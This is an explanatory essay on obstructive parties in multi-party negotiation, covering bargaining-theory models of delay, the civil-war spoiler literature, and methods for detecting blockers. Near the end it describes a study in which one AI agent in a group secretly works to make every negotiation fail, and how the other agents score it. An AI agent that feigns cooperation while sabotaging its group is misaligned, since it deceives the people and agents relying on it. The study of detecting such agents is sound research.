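# Obstructive and Blocking Agents in Multi-Party Negotiation, and How to Handle Them

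## What does it mean to block a negotiation?

Many agreements need the consent of several parties. A ceasefire holds only if every army that could break it stops firing, a coalition government needs every partner that its majority depends on, and a treaty may need the signature of every negotiating state. If one party doesn't agree, it can delay or prevent a settlement that the others want. Economists study this as a bargaining problem, political scientists study it in the talks that end civil wars, and researchers have begun to study it among AI agents that negotiate with one another. A *blocker* is any party whose refusal or delay prevents an agreement that enough others would accept, whatever that party's motive.

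Negotiations often fail. According to AMBA & BGA's *How To Overcome Negotiation Impasses*, an analysis of 25 million negotiations on eBay found that 55% ended without a deal, and survey respondents put the figure for their own most recent negotiations at 29%. Walter's *Committing to Peace* reports that only a third of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties then carried out. These figures don't separate deals that someone blocked from deals that were never possible. A buyer and a seller who part without a sale, for example, may have had no price that suited both, in which case nobody blocked the deal. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2025), Richard Shell, who teaches negotiation at Wharton, tells executives that "impasse is part of the game" and not a sign of failure.

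### Five parties and a sum of 100

To tell a blocked deal from an impossible one, it helps to start with what each party gets if there is no deal, its *no-deal payoff*. Negotiation teachers usually call the option behind it a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term from the handbook *Getting to Yes*. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, prefers "no-deal option" because people misread the acronym. They say they have no BATNA when they mean they have a bad one, but something always follows a refusal, even if it is unemployment or jail. They also assume that the alternative to a deal is to leave, although the best alternative for a party whose position improves with time may be to stay at the table and keep refusing. The no-deal payoff is therefore the expected value of everything that would follow a refusal, including further talks.

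Suppose five parties can create 100 together, and each gets 10 if they reach no deal. Their no-deal payoffs add up to 50, so a deal adds another 50, which is called the *surplus*. Splitting the 100 equally gives each party 20, twice what it would get without a deal.

How much one party can extract depends on the *decision rule*, which specifies how many parties, or which ones, must consent to an agreement. Under unanimity, all five are *veto players*, meaning that any one of them can block an agreement by withholding consent. The fifth party can then demand up to 60, because the other four need only 40 between them to do as well as they would without a deal, though they might well reject such a lopsided offer out of anger. If four votes of five were enough to bind everyone, a single refusal would no longer stop the agreement. An armed group with no seat and no vote is also a veto player if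 it can wreck whatever the others sign, so the formal rule alone does not determine who holds a veto.

The five can keep the equal split and still give one of them more. If the other four each hand over 3 of their 20, the fifth ends up with 32 and the rest with 17 each. Such a transfer is a *side-payment*, which is money, office or another benefit that a party receives for its consent, beyond its share in the agreement itself.

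All five parties hold the same veto, but they cannot all use it to demand 60, since the demands would total 300. The order of signing can therefore matter. Once four parties have settled for modest shares and only one signature is missing, the four gain nothing without it, so the last party can ask for most of their gain. A party that delays its consent for this reason is a *holdout*. *Hard bargainer* is the broader term for any party that wants an agreement but holds out for better terms, by delay or by other means.

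If the fifth party instead gets 120 when the talks fail, the others cannot offer it enough to win its consent. The agreement creates only 100, so even if they handed over all of it, the fifth party would be 20 short, and they would have given up the 40 they could have had without a deal. In *More Terms in Negotiation*, Rowe calls the point beyond which a party will not go its reservation point, and describes a negative bargaining range as one where the parties' reservation points leave no room between them. The parties then won't settle unless someone's reservation point moves. In the example, the bargaining range becomes negative when the fifth party's no-deal payoff rises above 60.

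| Fifth party's no-deal payoff | Sum of all five no-deal payoffs | Surplus | Share of the fifth party in any deal that all five could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 to 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 30 to 60 |
| 120 | 160 | −60 | none |

### Four motives for the same refusal

The fifth party turns down the equal split of 20. The other parties know that it refused but not why, and it could have at least four different motives.

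The blocking party may want better terms. Its no-deal payoff is 10 and the offer is worth twice that, but it refuses because it expects the others to come back with 30 or 40. Sebenius calls this a "tactical no". The refusal does no harm if the better offer arrives quickly, but all five parties lose a lot if it never comes or if a second party tries the same thing.

It may fear that the others will not honour the deal. Say that it would get nothing if they broke their word. A promise of 20 is then worth more than the certain 10 only if the chance that they keep it is better than even. Raising the promise helps up to a point: at one chance in five the others would have to promise more than 50. Below one chance in six, not even 60 is enough, and the others cannot promise more than that and keep their own 40. What such a party lacks is a guarantee. The paper *Civil War Termination* builds a model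 of war on this problem. A government and a rebel group can opt for power-sharing at any time, but each knows that sharing power amounts to a lottery between full control and elimination, so it can be safer to fight on and hope for better fortunes in the field. Walter's history fits the model, since combatants almost always went back to war unless a third party stepped in to enforce or verify the settlement. (The fit is not proof. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee the settlements that looked likely to last anyway.)

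Scholars disagree about how much obstruction fear explains. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, objects to scholars who trace every violation of a peace agreement to insecurity. He argues that parties in civil wars have different goals, and that even the best-designed power-sharing institutions are useless if one party wants exclusive power. His evidence is that some parties have accepted compromise and lived with it, in places such as El Salvador, South Africa and Mozambique, while others have not. This shows that goals differ, but not how often fear is the real reason for a refusal, and a party with larger ambitions has a strong incentive to plead fear.

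The fifth party may also really need more than the others offer. If another group has promised it 30, a share of 20 would leave it 10 worse off. A deal is still possible at any share between 30 and 60. But a hard bargainer with a no-deal payoff of 10 can claim to have 30, and the two will sound alike. A claim that starts as a bluff can also become true during the talks. Sebenius describes a "no to re-set", in which a party refuses, then improves its own alternatives or worsens the other side's before coming back. He cites Steve Holtzman, then an executive at Millennium Pharmaceuticals, who would call six other possible partners as soon as a deal with one looked likely, so that "your bluff is no longer a bluff, it's real".

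A party may also prefer no deal at all, as the one with a no-deal payoff of 120 does. Research on negotiation has paid little attention to this case. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the tasks used in experiments and found that they bias people toward agreement. It also assumes that one negotiator may prefer an impasse even when the bargaining zone is positive, that is, when some terms would suit both sides. This is consistent with the arithmetic above if the bargaining zone counts only the terms being negotiated. A party can gain from failure in ways outside the contract, such as through its reputation or through harm to a rival, and adding those gains to its no-deal payoff may eliminate the zone. *Negotiation Impasses* calls an impasse "forced" when only one negotiator expects to benefit from it, and a party that blocks because it prefers no deal produces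 this kind of impasse.

Such a party may still join the talks. In *Challenges to peacebuilding*, a volume edited by Newman and Richmond (2006), Karin Aggestam gives the example of Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Shamir, who accepted the American invitation to the 1991 Madrid peace conference. After losing the 1992 election, he admitted that he had gone mainly to escape American pressure and had meant to draw out the talks indefinitely while settlement of the West Bank continued. Talks can also bring publicity, recognition, intelligence about the enemy or time to rearm. Oliver Richmond's chapter uses "devious objectives" for any participation in a peace process without a commitment to compromise. The worst outcomes for this kind of party are an agreement and an open breakdown, so it will work to avoid both.

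The motive matters because it affects how a party responds to a better offer. Suppose the others raise their offer from 20 to 35. The party that needs 30 signs. The hard bargainer may also sign, in which case the others will have overpaid, since it would have settled for less. A party that sees a one-in-five chance of being paid values the new offer at 7 and still refuses. The party that can get 120 elsewhere also refuses. Real parties also mix these motives, and Aggestam points out that their goals can change during a peace process, so a correct reading in the first month may be wrong by the sixth.

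### Who counts as a spoiler

Scholars of civil war usually call an obstructive party a *spoiler*, but they disagree about how much the term should cover. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) introduced it in a narrow sense, for leaders and parties who see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power, outlook and interests, and who use violence to stop it. The later version of the study adds that a party can be a spoiler only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a full agreement, because before then there is no peace process to undermine.

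Stedman's definition is narrow because of the cases he studied. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi, signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost an election in 1992 and went back to war; about 300,000 people died. Stedman was writing for the outside bodies that oversee such agreements, and he went on to sort spoilers by their goals and match strategies to each type. A definition that picks out the lethal cases is useful for that purpose, but it excludes a delegation that stalls talks for three years without using violence.

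Newman and Richmond define spoilers far more broadly, as groups that actively try to hinder, delay or undermine a settlement, and the tactics they use to do so. The tactics may be violent or not, and the motives vary widely. The definition includes parties inside the talks that have no serious interest in compromise, as well as diasporas, foreign states and companies far from the fighting. In their view, almost any party may try spoiling at some stage, so the term describes a tactic better than a kind of actor.

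They are also warier of the label. A peace process can be unfair, and whoever calls a party a spoiler may be using the word to continue the conflict or to serve a third party's interests. In *Peace Building and Spoilers*, an article from the same year, Newman and Richmond (2006) note that parties with rational objections to the terms can look like spoilers to the other side even though they want a fairer process. Nathalie Tocci's chapter in the edited volume describes actions in Cyprus that one community regarded as spoiling and the other as legally and morally legitimate.

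The broad definition comes close to including ordinary politics. Newman and Richmond recognize this danger and propose treating a strategy as acceptable as long as it does not call into question the integrity of the peace framework as the final outcome. This works when everyone accepts the framework and disagrees only over details. But if a party objects to the framework itself, applying the test settles the dispute against that party in advance. Their other distinction, between obstruction meant to shape a process and obstruction meant to destroy it, seems more useful because it depends on the party's aim. They say parties inside a process usually want to shape it, since they value what the talks bring them.

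Teachers of negotiation use "spoiler" in a third way. A class in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Negotiation and Dispute Resolution in the Public Sector* (2021) is about spoilers "whose unspoken goal is to block any agreement", with no mention of violence. The three usages classify the fifth party differently. Under Stedman's, it is not a spoiler whatever its no-deal payoff, because it has only said no. Under MIT's, it is a spoiler if it wants no agreement on any terms and hides this. Newman and Richmond's definition could cover it even when its no-deal payoff is 10 and it is only dragging out the talks to get a larger share, at least if the talks were about peace.

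"Blocker" avoids the quarrel because it describes an effect without implying blame. Some blockers do great harm, and others are right to refuse. The example allows for either. When the fifth party's no-deal payoff is 120, its refusal denies the other four the chance of a gain, but the five together have 160 without the agreement and would have only 100 with it. If its no-deal payoff is 10 again, but the other four agree to divide 95 among themselves and leave it 5, the surplus is still 50 and four of the five parties are eager to sign. The fifth would lose half of what it has, and only its veto protects it.

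## Why would a rational party delay or refuse a deal?

A party that would lose by signing has an obvious reason to refuse. Delay is harder to explain when a deal would leave everyone better off. If two parties argue for two years and then settle on a 60–40 split, they could have signed the same deal on the first day and had two more years of gains. Economists try to explain such delays by starting with a model in which rational parties never delay, then dropping its assumptions one at a time.

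### A bargain without delay

The usual starting point is Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two parties divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. They swap roles after each refusal until someone accepts.

Suppose each round of waiting shrinks the pie's value by 10%, and call the proposer's share x. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x, which is worth 0.9x now. The current proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and keeps 1 − 0.9x. Both parties face the same situation whenever they propose, so 1 − 0.9x must equal x, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The first proposer offers 0.47 and the other party accepts at once. This is the game's only *equilibrium*, meaning the only set of strategies from which neither party would gain by departing at any stage.

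What the parties would lose by waiting determines how they split the pie, but they agree immediately. In a variant where every round costs each party a fixed sum, the first proposer gets the whole pie if its cost is the lower of the two, and agreement is again immediate.

The result depends on strong assumptions. There are only two parties, and neither can bind itself in advance to a position. Each knows what the other would gain from a deal and lose from delay, and each is sure that the other will accept any offer that beats waiting. A party without a deal gets the same payoff whatever anyone else does.

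### Pretending to be stubborn

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) allow for a small chance that a party is "irrational", meaning that it demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and never accepts less. A flexible party has a reason to pretend to be stubborn, because nobody can tell the two apart while they behave alike.

A party that is only pretending to be stubborn would reveal this by making a softer offer, which would weaken its position. Abreu and Gul build on a 1991 result by the economist Roger Myerson. If everyone knows that one side is flexible, while the other may be stubborn, and offers come quickly, the flexible side gives in almost at once, even when stubbornness is very unlikely. It gains nothing by waiting because the other side can keep pretending. When both sides may be stubborn, each can therefore only keep its demand or accept the other's. Economists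 call this contest a *war of attrition*.

Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives how fast the parties give in. Let both demand the same share a, which is more than half the pie, and let both discount the future at rate r. A party that gives in now gets 1 − a. Waiting costs it r(1 − a) per unit of time, because the same payoff comes later. But the opponent may give in first, at some rate λ, and the party then gets a instead of 1 − a, which is a gain of 2a − 1. Waiting therefore brings in λ(2a − 1) per unit of time. If this gain were larger than the cost, a flexible party would never give in, and if it were smaller, the party would give in immediately. For the contest to continue, the two must be equal:

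λ(2a − 1) = r(1 − a), so λ = r(1 − a) / (2a − 1)

With demands of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.1, λ is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 0.2 per period. Since both sides give in at this rate, the wait averages 2.5 periods if stubborn parties are rare. A flexible party is always indifferent between giving in and holding on, so its expected payoff is what it would get by giving in at the start, which is 0.4. The two sides together expect 0.8 from a pie of 1, so delay destroys a fifth of the value. Larger demands make this much worse, as the same calculation shows for other values of a:

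| Share that each side demands | Concession rate per period | Average wait in periods | Expected payoff of each side | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 15 | 0.2 | 60% |

The discount rate does not affect the last column. If it doubles for both sides, they give in twice as fast but still lose the same share of the value. A mediator who puts equal pressure on both sides therefore gets an earlier deal without reducing that loss. Persuading both sides to lower their demands from 0.6 to 0.55 would halve it.

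If one party is less patient than the other, it may give in immediately. Suppose both demand 0.6 and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, but one has a discount rate of 0.1 and the other 0.05. The impatient side then gives in at the start with a probability of 90%. Waiting is worthwhile for it only if its opponent is likely to concede soon, so if the opponent holds out, it soon looks truly stubborn. The impatient side builds the same reputation more slowly, and can catch up only if it was very likely to give in at the start and didn't.

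Abreu and Gul prove that as the chance that a party is stubborn approaches zero, delay disappears except in special cases, such as when identical parties have few demands to choose from. If the parties can choose from a wide range of demands, their shares end up inversely proportional to their discount rates. The theory therefore predicts long standoffs when the parties are evenly matched or stubborn parties are common, and a quick surrender otherwise.

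In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory and found that subjects imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced. They describe the data as qualitatively consistent with the theory, so the experiment supports the motive for pretending to be obstinate more than it supports the exact rates in the table.

### Waiting to prove a strong position

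A party may also hold out because the others don't know its no-deal payoff. Take the five parties who can create 100 together, and suppose the fifth has a no-deal payoff of either 10 or 30. The others would like to offer it 20 in the first case and 35 in the second, but in both cases it will claim that its no-deal payoff is 30.

Waiting can distinguish a strong party from a weak one because the weak party loses more by going without a deal. Suppose all these payoffs accrue evenly over ten years, so that a party that signs after six years gets four-tenths of the deal's value, plus six-tenths of its no-deal payoff. A weak party, with a no-deal payoff of 10, would get 14 from waiting six years for the offer of 35 and 6 from the years before. That total of 20 is what it could have had on the first day, so it gains nothing by pretending to be strong. A strong party, with a no-deal payoff of 30,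 would get 14 plus 18, or 32, which is more than it would get by never signing. Six years of refusal therefore prove that the party is strong, but the delay wastes 18 of the 30 in surplus that an immediate deal with it would have created. A higher later offer would require a longer wait to prove the same thing, such as seven and a half years for an offer of 50.

Private information doesn't always lead to delay, though. Abreu and Gul discuss the *Coase conjecture*, which concerns a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay. If the seller can make new offers quickly, the two agree almost immediately at the price the least eager kind of buyer would pay, because every buyer knows that a lower offer will soon follow a high one. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* reaches a similar result for a party that doesn't know how patient its opponent is. If the stubborn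 types never waver, the talks very probably end almost at once, and the uninformed party gets about what it would have got from an opponent it knew to be the more patient kind.

So in the example, the wait lasts six years only if the other four can hold off raising their offer until then. If they can't, the party with a no-deal payoff of 10 soon gets 35 as well. Models in which both sides have private information and both make offers tend to have many equilibria, and Abreu and Gul present their focus on stubbornness partly as a practical way to deal with this.

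The remedy is therefore to give a party a quicker way to prove its strength than years of refusal, such as showing a rival's written offer, opening its books or letting an inspector count its troops.

### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made famous a different tactic, in which a negotiator visibly becomes unable to accept less than, say, 60 out of 100. The other side must then choose between 40 and nothing. A union leader might do this by publicly promising the members a figure, knowing that a leader who accepted less would lose the job.

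Publicly swearing to accept no less than a certain share can prevent a deal if both parties do it. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, would normally split it evenly and get nothing without a deal. Each decides at the same moment whether to swear publicly that it will accept no less than 60. Each oath has an independent 15% chance of binding, and otherwise the party finds a way to back down. If the other party stays silent, swearing raises a party's expected payoff from 50 to 51.5. If the other party swears, swearing raises it from 48.5 to 48.9. Both parties therefore swear, and each expects 48.9 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had sworn. About once in 44 cases, both oaths bind and there is no deal.

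If an oath binds with a probability above 20%, swearing is no longer the best response to another party's oath. Each party would then prefer to be the only one that swears, so each tries to swear first. Abreu and Gul describe a model by Kambe in which negotiators choose their demands freely and may then become attached to them. In that model, the loss disappears as the chance of attachment approaches zero.

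When commitment rather than feigned stubbornness prevents a deal, the parties can't undo the failure by changing their minds later. Commitment is most likely where negotiators announce demands in public and face serious consequences for retreating. This is a reason to keep opening positions confidential and to build packages that let a committed party claim it kept its word.

### Agreements that last

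How long an agreement will last also affects how hard the parties fight over its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds that states have more trouble reaching an agreement when they expect to deal with each other for many years. Political scientists had long argued that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because each state can punish the other for cheating, and Fearon accepts that it helps states keep an agreement once they have one.

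In his model, two states choose between two versions of a treaty. Both states prefer either version to none, but they disagree over which is better. They hold out until one gives way, and afterwards each has to resist the temptation to cheat. State 1 gets x per year from the version it prefers and y from the other, while state 2 gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Each year without a treaty costs them c₁ and c₂, and both discount the future at rate r. If they don't settle at once, then:

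expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

With x = 0.6, y = 0.4, r = 0.1 and no losses apart from the forgone benefits, the expected delay is 2.5 years. This matches the result for two possibly stubborn parties who each demand 0.6, since the stakes are the same. If r falls to 0.01, the expected delay rises to 25 years, because a patient state gives more weight to the long-term advantage of the better treaty, and another year of waiting matters little by comparison.

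The loss is still a fifth of the total when valued at the states' own discount rates. But people have to live with the arms race or the closed border for ten times as long.

Enforcement also affects whether parties bargain seriously, because they do so only over deals they expect to last. If neither version of the treaty would last, a state may as well hold out forever, or concede and then ignore what it signed. Fearon points out that serious talks therefore take place mainly where enforcement problems can be solved, so to researchers who observe those talks, disputes over terms may look like the main obstacle to cooperation in general.

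One remedy is to make less depend on each agreement. Fearon extends his argument to cooperation that lasts for a limited time, which implies that parties should agree more easily on a ten-year treaty than on a permanent one. Some international regimes already schedule regular renegotiation. But a short horizon also weakens the threat of punishment. Better monitoring helps here, because a party gains less from cheating if the others notice quickly. Making the lack of a treaty more harmful to both states also speeds agreement. With c₁ and c₂ at 0.5 each, the expected delay at r = 0.1 falls from 2.5 years to 1.1, although both states suffer that harm while they wait.

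Some features of the model are hard to believe. The rate at which a state gives in depends on the other state's costs, not its own, because it has to keep the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The model also allows only two versions of the treaty, when most issues can be split in many ways. Fearon argues in its defence that compromises may be hard to produce when leaders must win over ministries and interest groups for every new proposal. He cites international crises, American–Soviet arms talks and rounds of world trade negotiations as cases where each side waited for the other to move. He also notes that in statistical studies of strikes, war-of-attrition models tend to do better than models in which offers change continuously.

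### The advantage of selling last

When an agreement needs the consent of several parties, they can have reason to delay even if everyone is flexible and fully informed. Suppose a developer needs five plots of land, which are worth 100 together and nothing separately. She buys them one at a time and cannot recover what she has already paid. At each purchase, she and the owner split equally the value she still stands to gain.

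Working backwards from the last purchase gives the prices. When only one plot is missing, the developer can't recover her earlier payments, so the last purchase creates 100 and the last owner gets 50. With two plots missing, the developer knows she will keep only 50 after the final purchase, so she splits that 50 with the fourth owner, who gets 25. The third gets 12.5, the second about 6 and the first about 3, which leaves about 3 for the developer. If she has to spend 5 on surveys before she starts, she abandons the project, even though it would have created 95 after that cost.

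The last owner to sell gets sixteen times as much as the first. Even if the money loses 10% of its value with each year of waiting, an owner does better by selling last in 26 years than by selling first today. But only one owner can be last, so they may all stay away from the talks.

In *A model of seller holdout* (2004), Menezes and Pitchford study one buyer and two sellers who can skip the first round of negotiation. They prove that holdout occurs only if the objects are complementary, or worth more together than apart. As complementarity rises, holdout becomes more likely and more wasteful. In their paper *The Hold-Out Problem* (2000), each owner chooses the probability of going to the negotiating table.

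A simplified version with two plots, again worth 100 together, shows how this produces delay. Each round of waiting reduces the value of a payment by 10%. If both owners turn up, they sell in random order for 25 and 50, so each expects 37.5. If only one turns up, he gets 22.5, because the developer has to wait for the second plot. The other owner gets 50 in the next round, worth 45 today. One possible outcome is that one owner always goes first and the other always waits. But if neither agrees to go first, each has only about a 10% chance of turning up in each round, and on average about four rounds pass before anyone appears.

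The trouble arises because the developer cannot recover her payments. Suppose instead that each payment falls due only once all five owners have sold. The last owner can then bargain only over what the developer has not yet promised to the others. Under the same rule of equal splits, the developer and each owner get a sixth of the value, or 16.7, whatever the order, so nobody gains by being last. This remedy fails if the last owner can force the others to reopen their contracts. A government runs the same risk as the developer when it buys off armed groups one by one with ministries it can't take back.

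Competition among sellers also helps, because a developer with several possible sites doesn't depend on any one owner. Sarkar and Gupta analyse how this competition offsets the effect of complementarity on the buyer's share. *Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) proposes fixing the owners' shares of the profit in advance, so that delay can't increase them, and adding a tax that makes each owner bear the cost its decision imposes on the others. It argues that fully respecting the property rights of many sellers eventually eliminates all trade. The scheme protects the owners as a group but each individual only approximately, so it limits the veto that can protect an honest objector.

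### When other people's deals do harm

A party may also care about agreements that it has no part in. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) studies a seller with a single object and several buyers. Each buyer loses if a rival gets the object, and the size of the loss depends on which rival gets it. The paper's example is American television networks and the Olympic Games. According to one press estimate, CBS's coverage of the Lillehammer Games cut NBC's advertising revenue by $12–14 million but Fox's by only $3 million.

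In their model, the seller meets one randomly chosen buyer per round and can either name a price or wait, until a deadline ends the game. In one example with three buyers, the object is worth 10 to buyer 3 and very slightly more to buyers 1 and 2. Buyers 1 and 2 each lose 1 if the other gets it, but 5 if buyer 3 does. Buyer 3 loses nothing, whoever gets it.

No sale can take place until the last three rounds, however long the game is, even though buyers 1 and 2 both want to keep the object from buyer 3. With four rounds left, the seller can expect about 11.56 by waiting, while buyer 1 would pay at most about 11.44. Buyer 1 holds back because buyer 2 may well buy the object instead, which would save buyer 1 the price and harm it much less than a sale to buyer 3. Buyer 2 reasons the same way, so each waits for the other to buy. In one case in 27, the seller meets only buyer 3 in the last three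 rounds and sells to it.

The parties lose nothing by waiting in this example, so Jehiel and Moldovanu stress that the delay is not wasteful. If they do lose something by waiting, delay can persist and becomes wasteful. In *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities* (1995), Jehiel and Moldovanu find that harm to outsiders can produce long delays even in games with no final round.

States that would all lose from a rival's pact can get stuck in the same way if each waits for another to take on the burden of stopping it. The threatened parties can avoid this by acting together and sharing the burden. In the example with three buyers, an earlier deadline would also help, because it would remove the idle rounds and leave the last three rounds unchanged.

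This kind of harm also makes no-deal payoffs less certain. If the other four parties can sign a separate pact that hurts the fifth, its no-deal payoff may fall from 10 to 2, and it will accept less to be included. If the joint agreement itself causes the harm, the fifth party will refuse until the others compensate it. They can do so and still benefit only if together they gain more than it loses.

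### When everyone expects delay

Several parties can also delay simply because each expects the others to. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit Avner Shaked and Maria Herrero with discovering that versions of Rubinstein's game have many equilibria when more than two parties bargain.

To see why, suppose that five parties must agree unanimously and all expect a particular division, however lopsided. If the proposer offers a different one, at least one of the other four gets at most a quarter of the pie. Suppose everyone expects that party to refuse and then receive the whole pie in the next round. Unless waiting a round shrinks the pie by at least three-quarters, the party does better by refusing, so the proposer gains nothing by departing from the expected division. Similar expectations can sustain delay if each party withholds a reasonable offer because it thinks making one would leave it worse off.

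Even two parties can face this problem if their actions during the dispute affect what they earn, as when a union can strike or keep working while talks continue. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, add such actions to Rubinstein's game and find that it can have several equilibria.

Delay can get worse as the number of parties grows. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, Cai (2000) models one party who bargains with each of the others in turn and pays them in cash. If the parties are patient enough, long delays can occur, and they can lengthen quickly as more parties join. With many parties, they may never agree. *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (Cai, 2003) covers the case where the central party can move back and forth between the others and play them off against each other. Some equilibria still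 involve wasteful delay, and the longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. Chen and Luo (2008) also find an equilibrium with delay in a related game, but they show that every efficient division that leaves nobody worse off than without a deal can be an equilibrium outcome.

These results show that delay is possible among rational, fully informed parties, but not how common it is. The theory is hard to refute because it allows five parties to agree at once, after a year or never. Still, it suggests that a stalemate may have no single culprit and that changing the parties' expectations may end it. A mediator can change those expectations by proposing one draft for everyone to respond to, or by setting an order in which the parties must answer. Merging parties into blocs should also help. If the longest delay grows with the square of the number of players,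 combining ten parties into five blocs cuts it to about a quarter. However, the members of each bloc must then agree among themselves, which can recreate the problem on a smaller scale.

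## How can a blocker be told from an honest hard bargainer?

A blocker that prefers no deal has good reason to sound like a hard bargainer. If it admitted its aim, the others could stop making offers and look for a way around it.

### Counting refusals

Suppose that one party in ten is a blocker of this kind and the rest are hard bargainers. Blockers reject 90% of reasonable offers and accept the rest to appear cooperative. Hard bargainers reject 70% because they expect something better to follow. Out of 100 parties, 10 are blockers, and about 6 of them will reject five reasonable offers in a row (0.9⁵ = 0.59). About 15 of the 90 hard bargainers will do the same (0.7⁵ = 0.17). A party that has refused five times therefore has only about a 28% chance of being a blocker, so accusing it of blocking would probably be wrong.

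The odds that a party is a blocker start at 1 to 9, and by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Nine refusals raise the probability above 50%, and eighteen raise it above 90%. A single acceptance divides the odds by three, which cancels more than four refusals.

Even this overstates what the others learn, because it treats each refusal as new evidence. A party that can get 30 elsewhere will refuse an offer of 20 every time, for the same reason. If the first refusal guarantees the next four for either type of party, the probability that it is a blocker rises to 12.5% after the first and stays there. The others then learn nothing by repeating the offer, and need to make one that a hard bargainer and a blocker would answer differently.

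### Giving the party what it asks for

One such offer gives the party everything it says it wants. Suppose a hard bargainer rejects this offer only 5% of the time, while a blocker still rejects it 90% of the time. One rejection multiplies the odds that the party is a blocker by 18, raising the probability from 10% to 67%. An acceptance lowers it to about 1%, but the parties then have a deal, so the question matters much less.

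| What the party has done | Probability of a blocker if 1 party in 10 is one | Probability if 1 party in 100 is one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 1% |
| Refused one reasonable offer | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Refused five reasonable offers | 28% | 3% |
| Refused everything it asked for | 67% | 15% |
| Refused five offers, then everything it asked for | 88% | 39% |

As the last column shows, the same behaviour is much weaker evidence of a blocker where blockers are rare. The result also depends on how often a hard bargainer would reject the offer. If fear that the others will break their word raises that rate from 5% to 20%, one rejection brings the probability of a blocker to only 33%. A test offer should therefore come with a guarantee, such as money that a third party already holds.

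The main drawback of test offers is that honest parties accept them. In the example of five parties who can create 100 together and get 10 each without a deal, suppose the fifth demands 50 but would have settled for 25. If the other four offer 50 and it accepts, they have given up 25 more than they needed to. They still have 50 between them, against 40 with no deal, so the test makes sense if the talks are about to collapse, but not if another month of bargaining would have brought the demand down. Also, once parties learn that five refusals bring an offer of everything they want, hard bargainers will refuse five times to get it.

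Asking "would you sign if we gave you 50?" is less risky than offering 50, since the question doesn't commit the parties asking it. A blocker can say yes and raise a new objection later, but the others could then point to its broken promise.

A blocker can also evade the test by changing its demands. For example, it might ask for 50 and, once the others offer 50, claim to need control over appointments too. Or it can demand more than 60 from the start, which the other four can't give.

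In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) give AI agents a rule for such cases. Their agents negotiate repeatedly in groups of five, and one of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail. Under one of their scoring methods, agents mark a party down if, without explanation, it either raises a new, conflicting obstacle after the others have met its objection, or calls another term essential after promising to accept once one term changes. Firmness, refusals and unmet demands don't count against a party on their own.

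This is a better test than counting refusals, but a blocker can invent an explanation. Honest parties also change their demands, for instance when a rival makes them a better offer during the talks. The other parties can make evasion harder by asking for a complete written list of demands before offering anything, and by asking for proof when the list grows.

### Keeping score

Parties that deal with each other often can keep a record of each other's conduct. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn such a record into a score. They designed it for strangers who trade online, where going to court often costs more than the goods are worth. After r good and s bad observations:

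trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score estimates the probability that the next observation will be good, assuming that every value of that probability was equally likely at the start. A party with no record gets 0.5. Eight good observations and two bad ones give 0.75 (9/12), while eighty good and twenty bad give 0.79, because a longer record pulls the score closer to the raw 80%.

Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of old observations by multiplying the existing totals by a factor below 1 whenever a new observation arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the totals never exceed the equivalent of ten observations, so even a perfect record cannot raise the score above 11/12. This lets a party that has changed its behavior recover its score, but it also lets a blocker wait until its past obstruction counts for little.

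The basic formula gives every observation equal weight, which a blocker can exploit. Suppose the five parties vote ten times. In eight of the votes, the blocker can't change the outcome, so it votes with the majority. In the other two its vote is decisive, and it votes no. It has obstructed at every opportunity and still scores 0.75. If the others count only the two decisive votes, it scores 0.25. An honest party might also have voted yes eight times and no twice, but with both no votes on proposals that were already going to fail. If exactly two of its yes votes were decisive, it would score 0.75 on either count.

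Online traders had already exploited this weakness. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by rating each other favourably and making honest sales beforehand. The beta system can give more weight to feedback on high-value transactions, and negotiators could likewise give more weight to votes that decide an outcome.

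Sarker and colleagues use a measure of this kind in a game where a proposal fails if two of the four voting parties refuse. Among proposals that failed with exactly two refusals, where either refuser could have saved the deal, they calculate how often each party was one of the two. They point out that an honest party that turns down a bad deal can get the same score as a saboteur. Close votes may also be rare, so the record takes longer to build. Simultaneous voting helps because a blocker then has to guess when its vote will matter.

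### Mistaking a strong position for a difficult character

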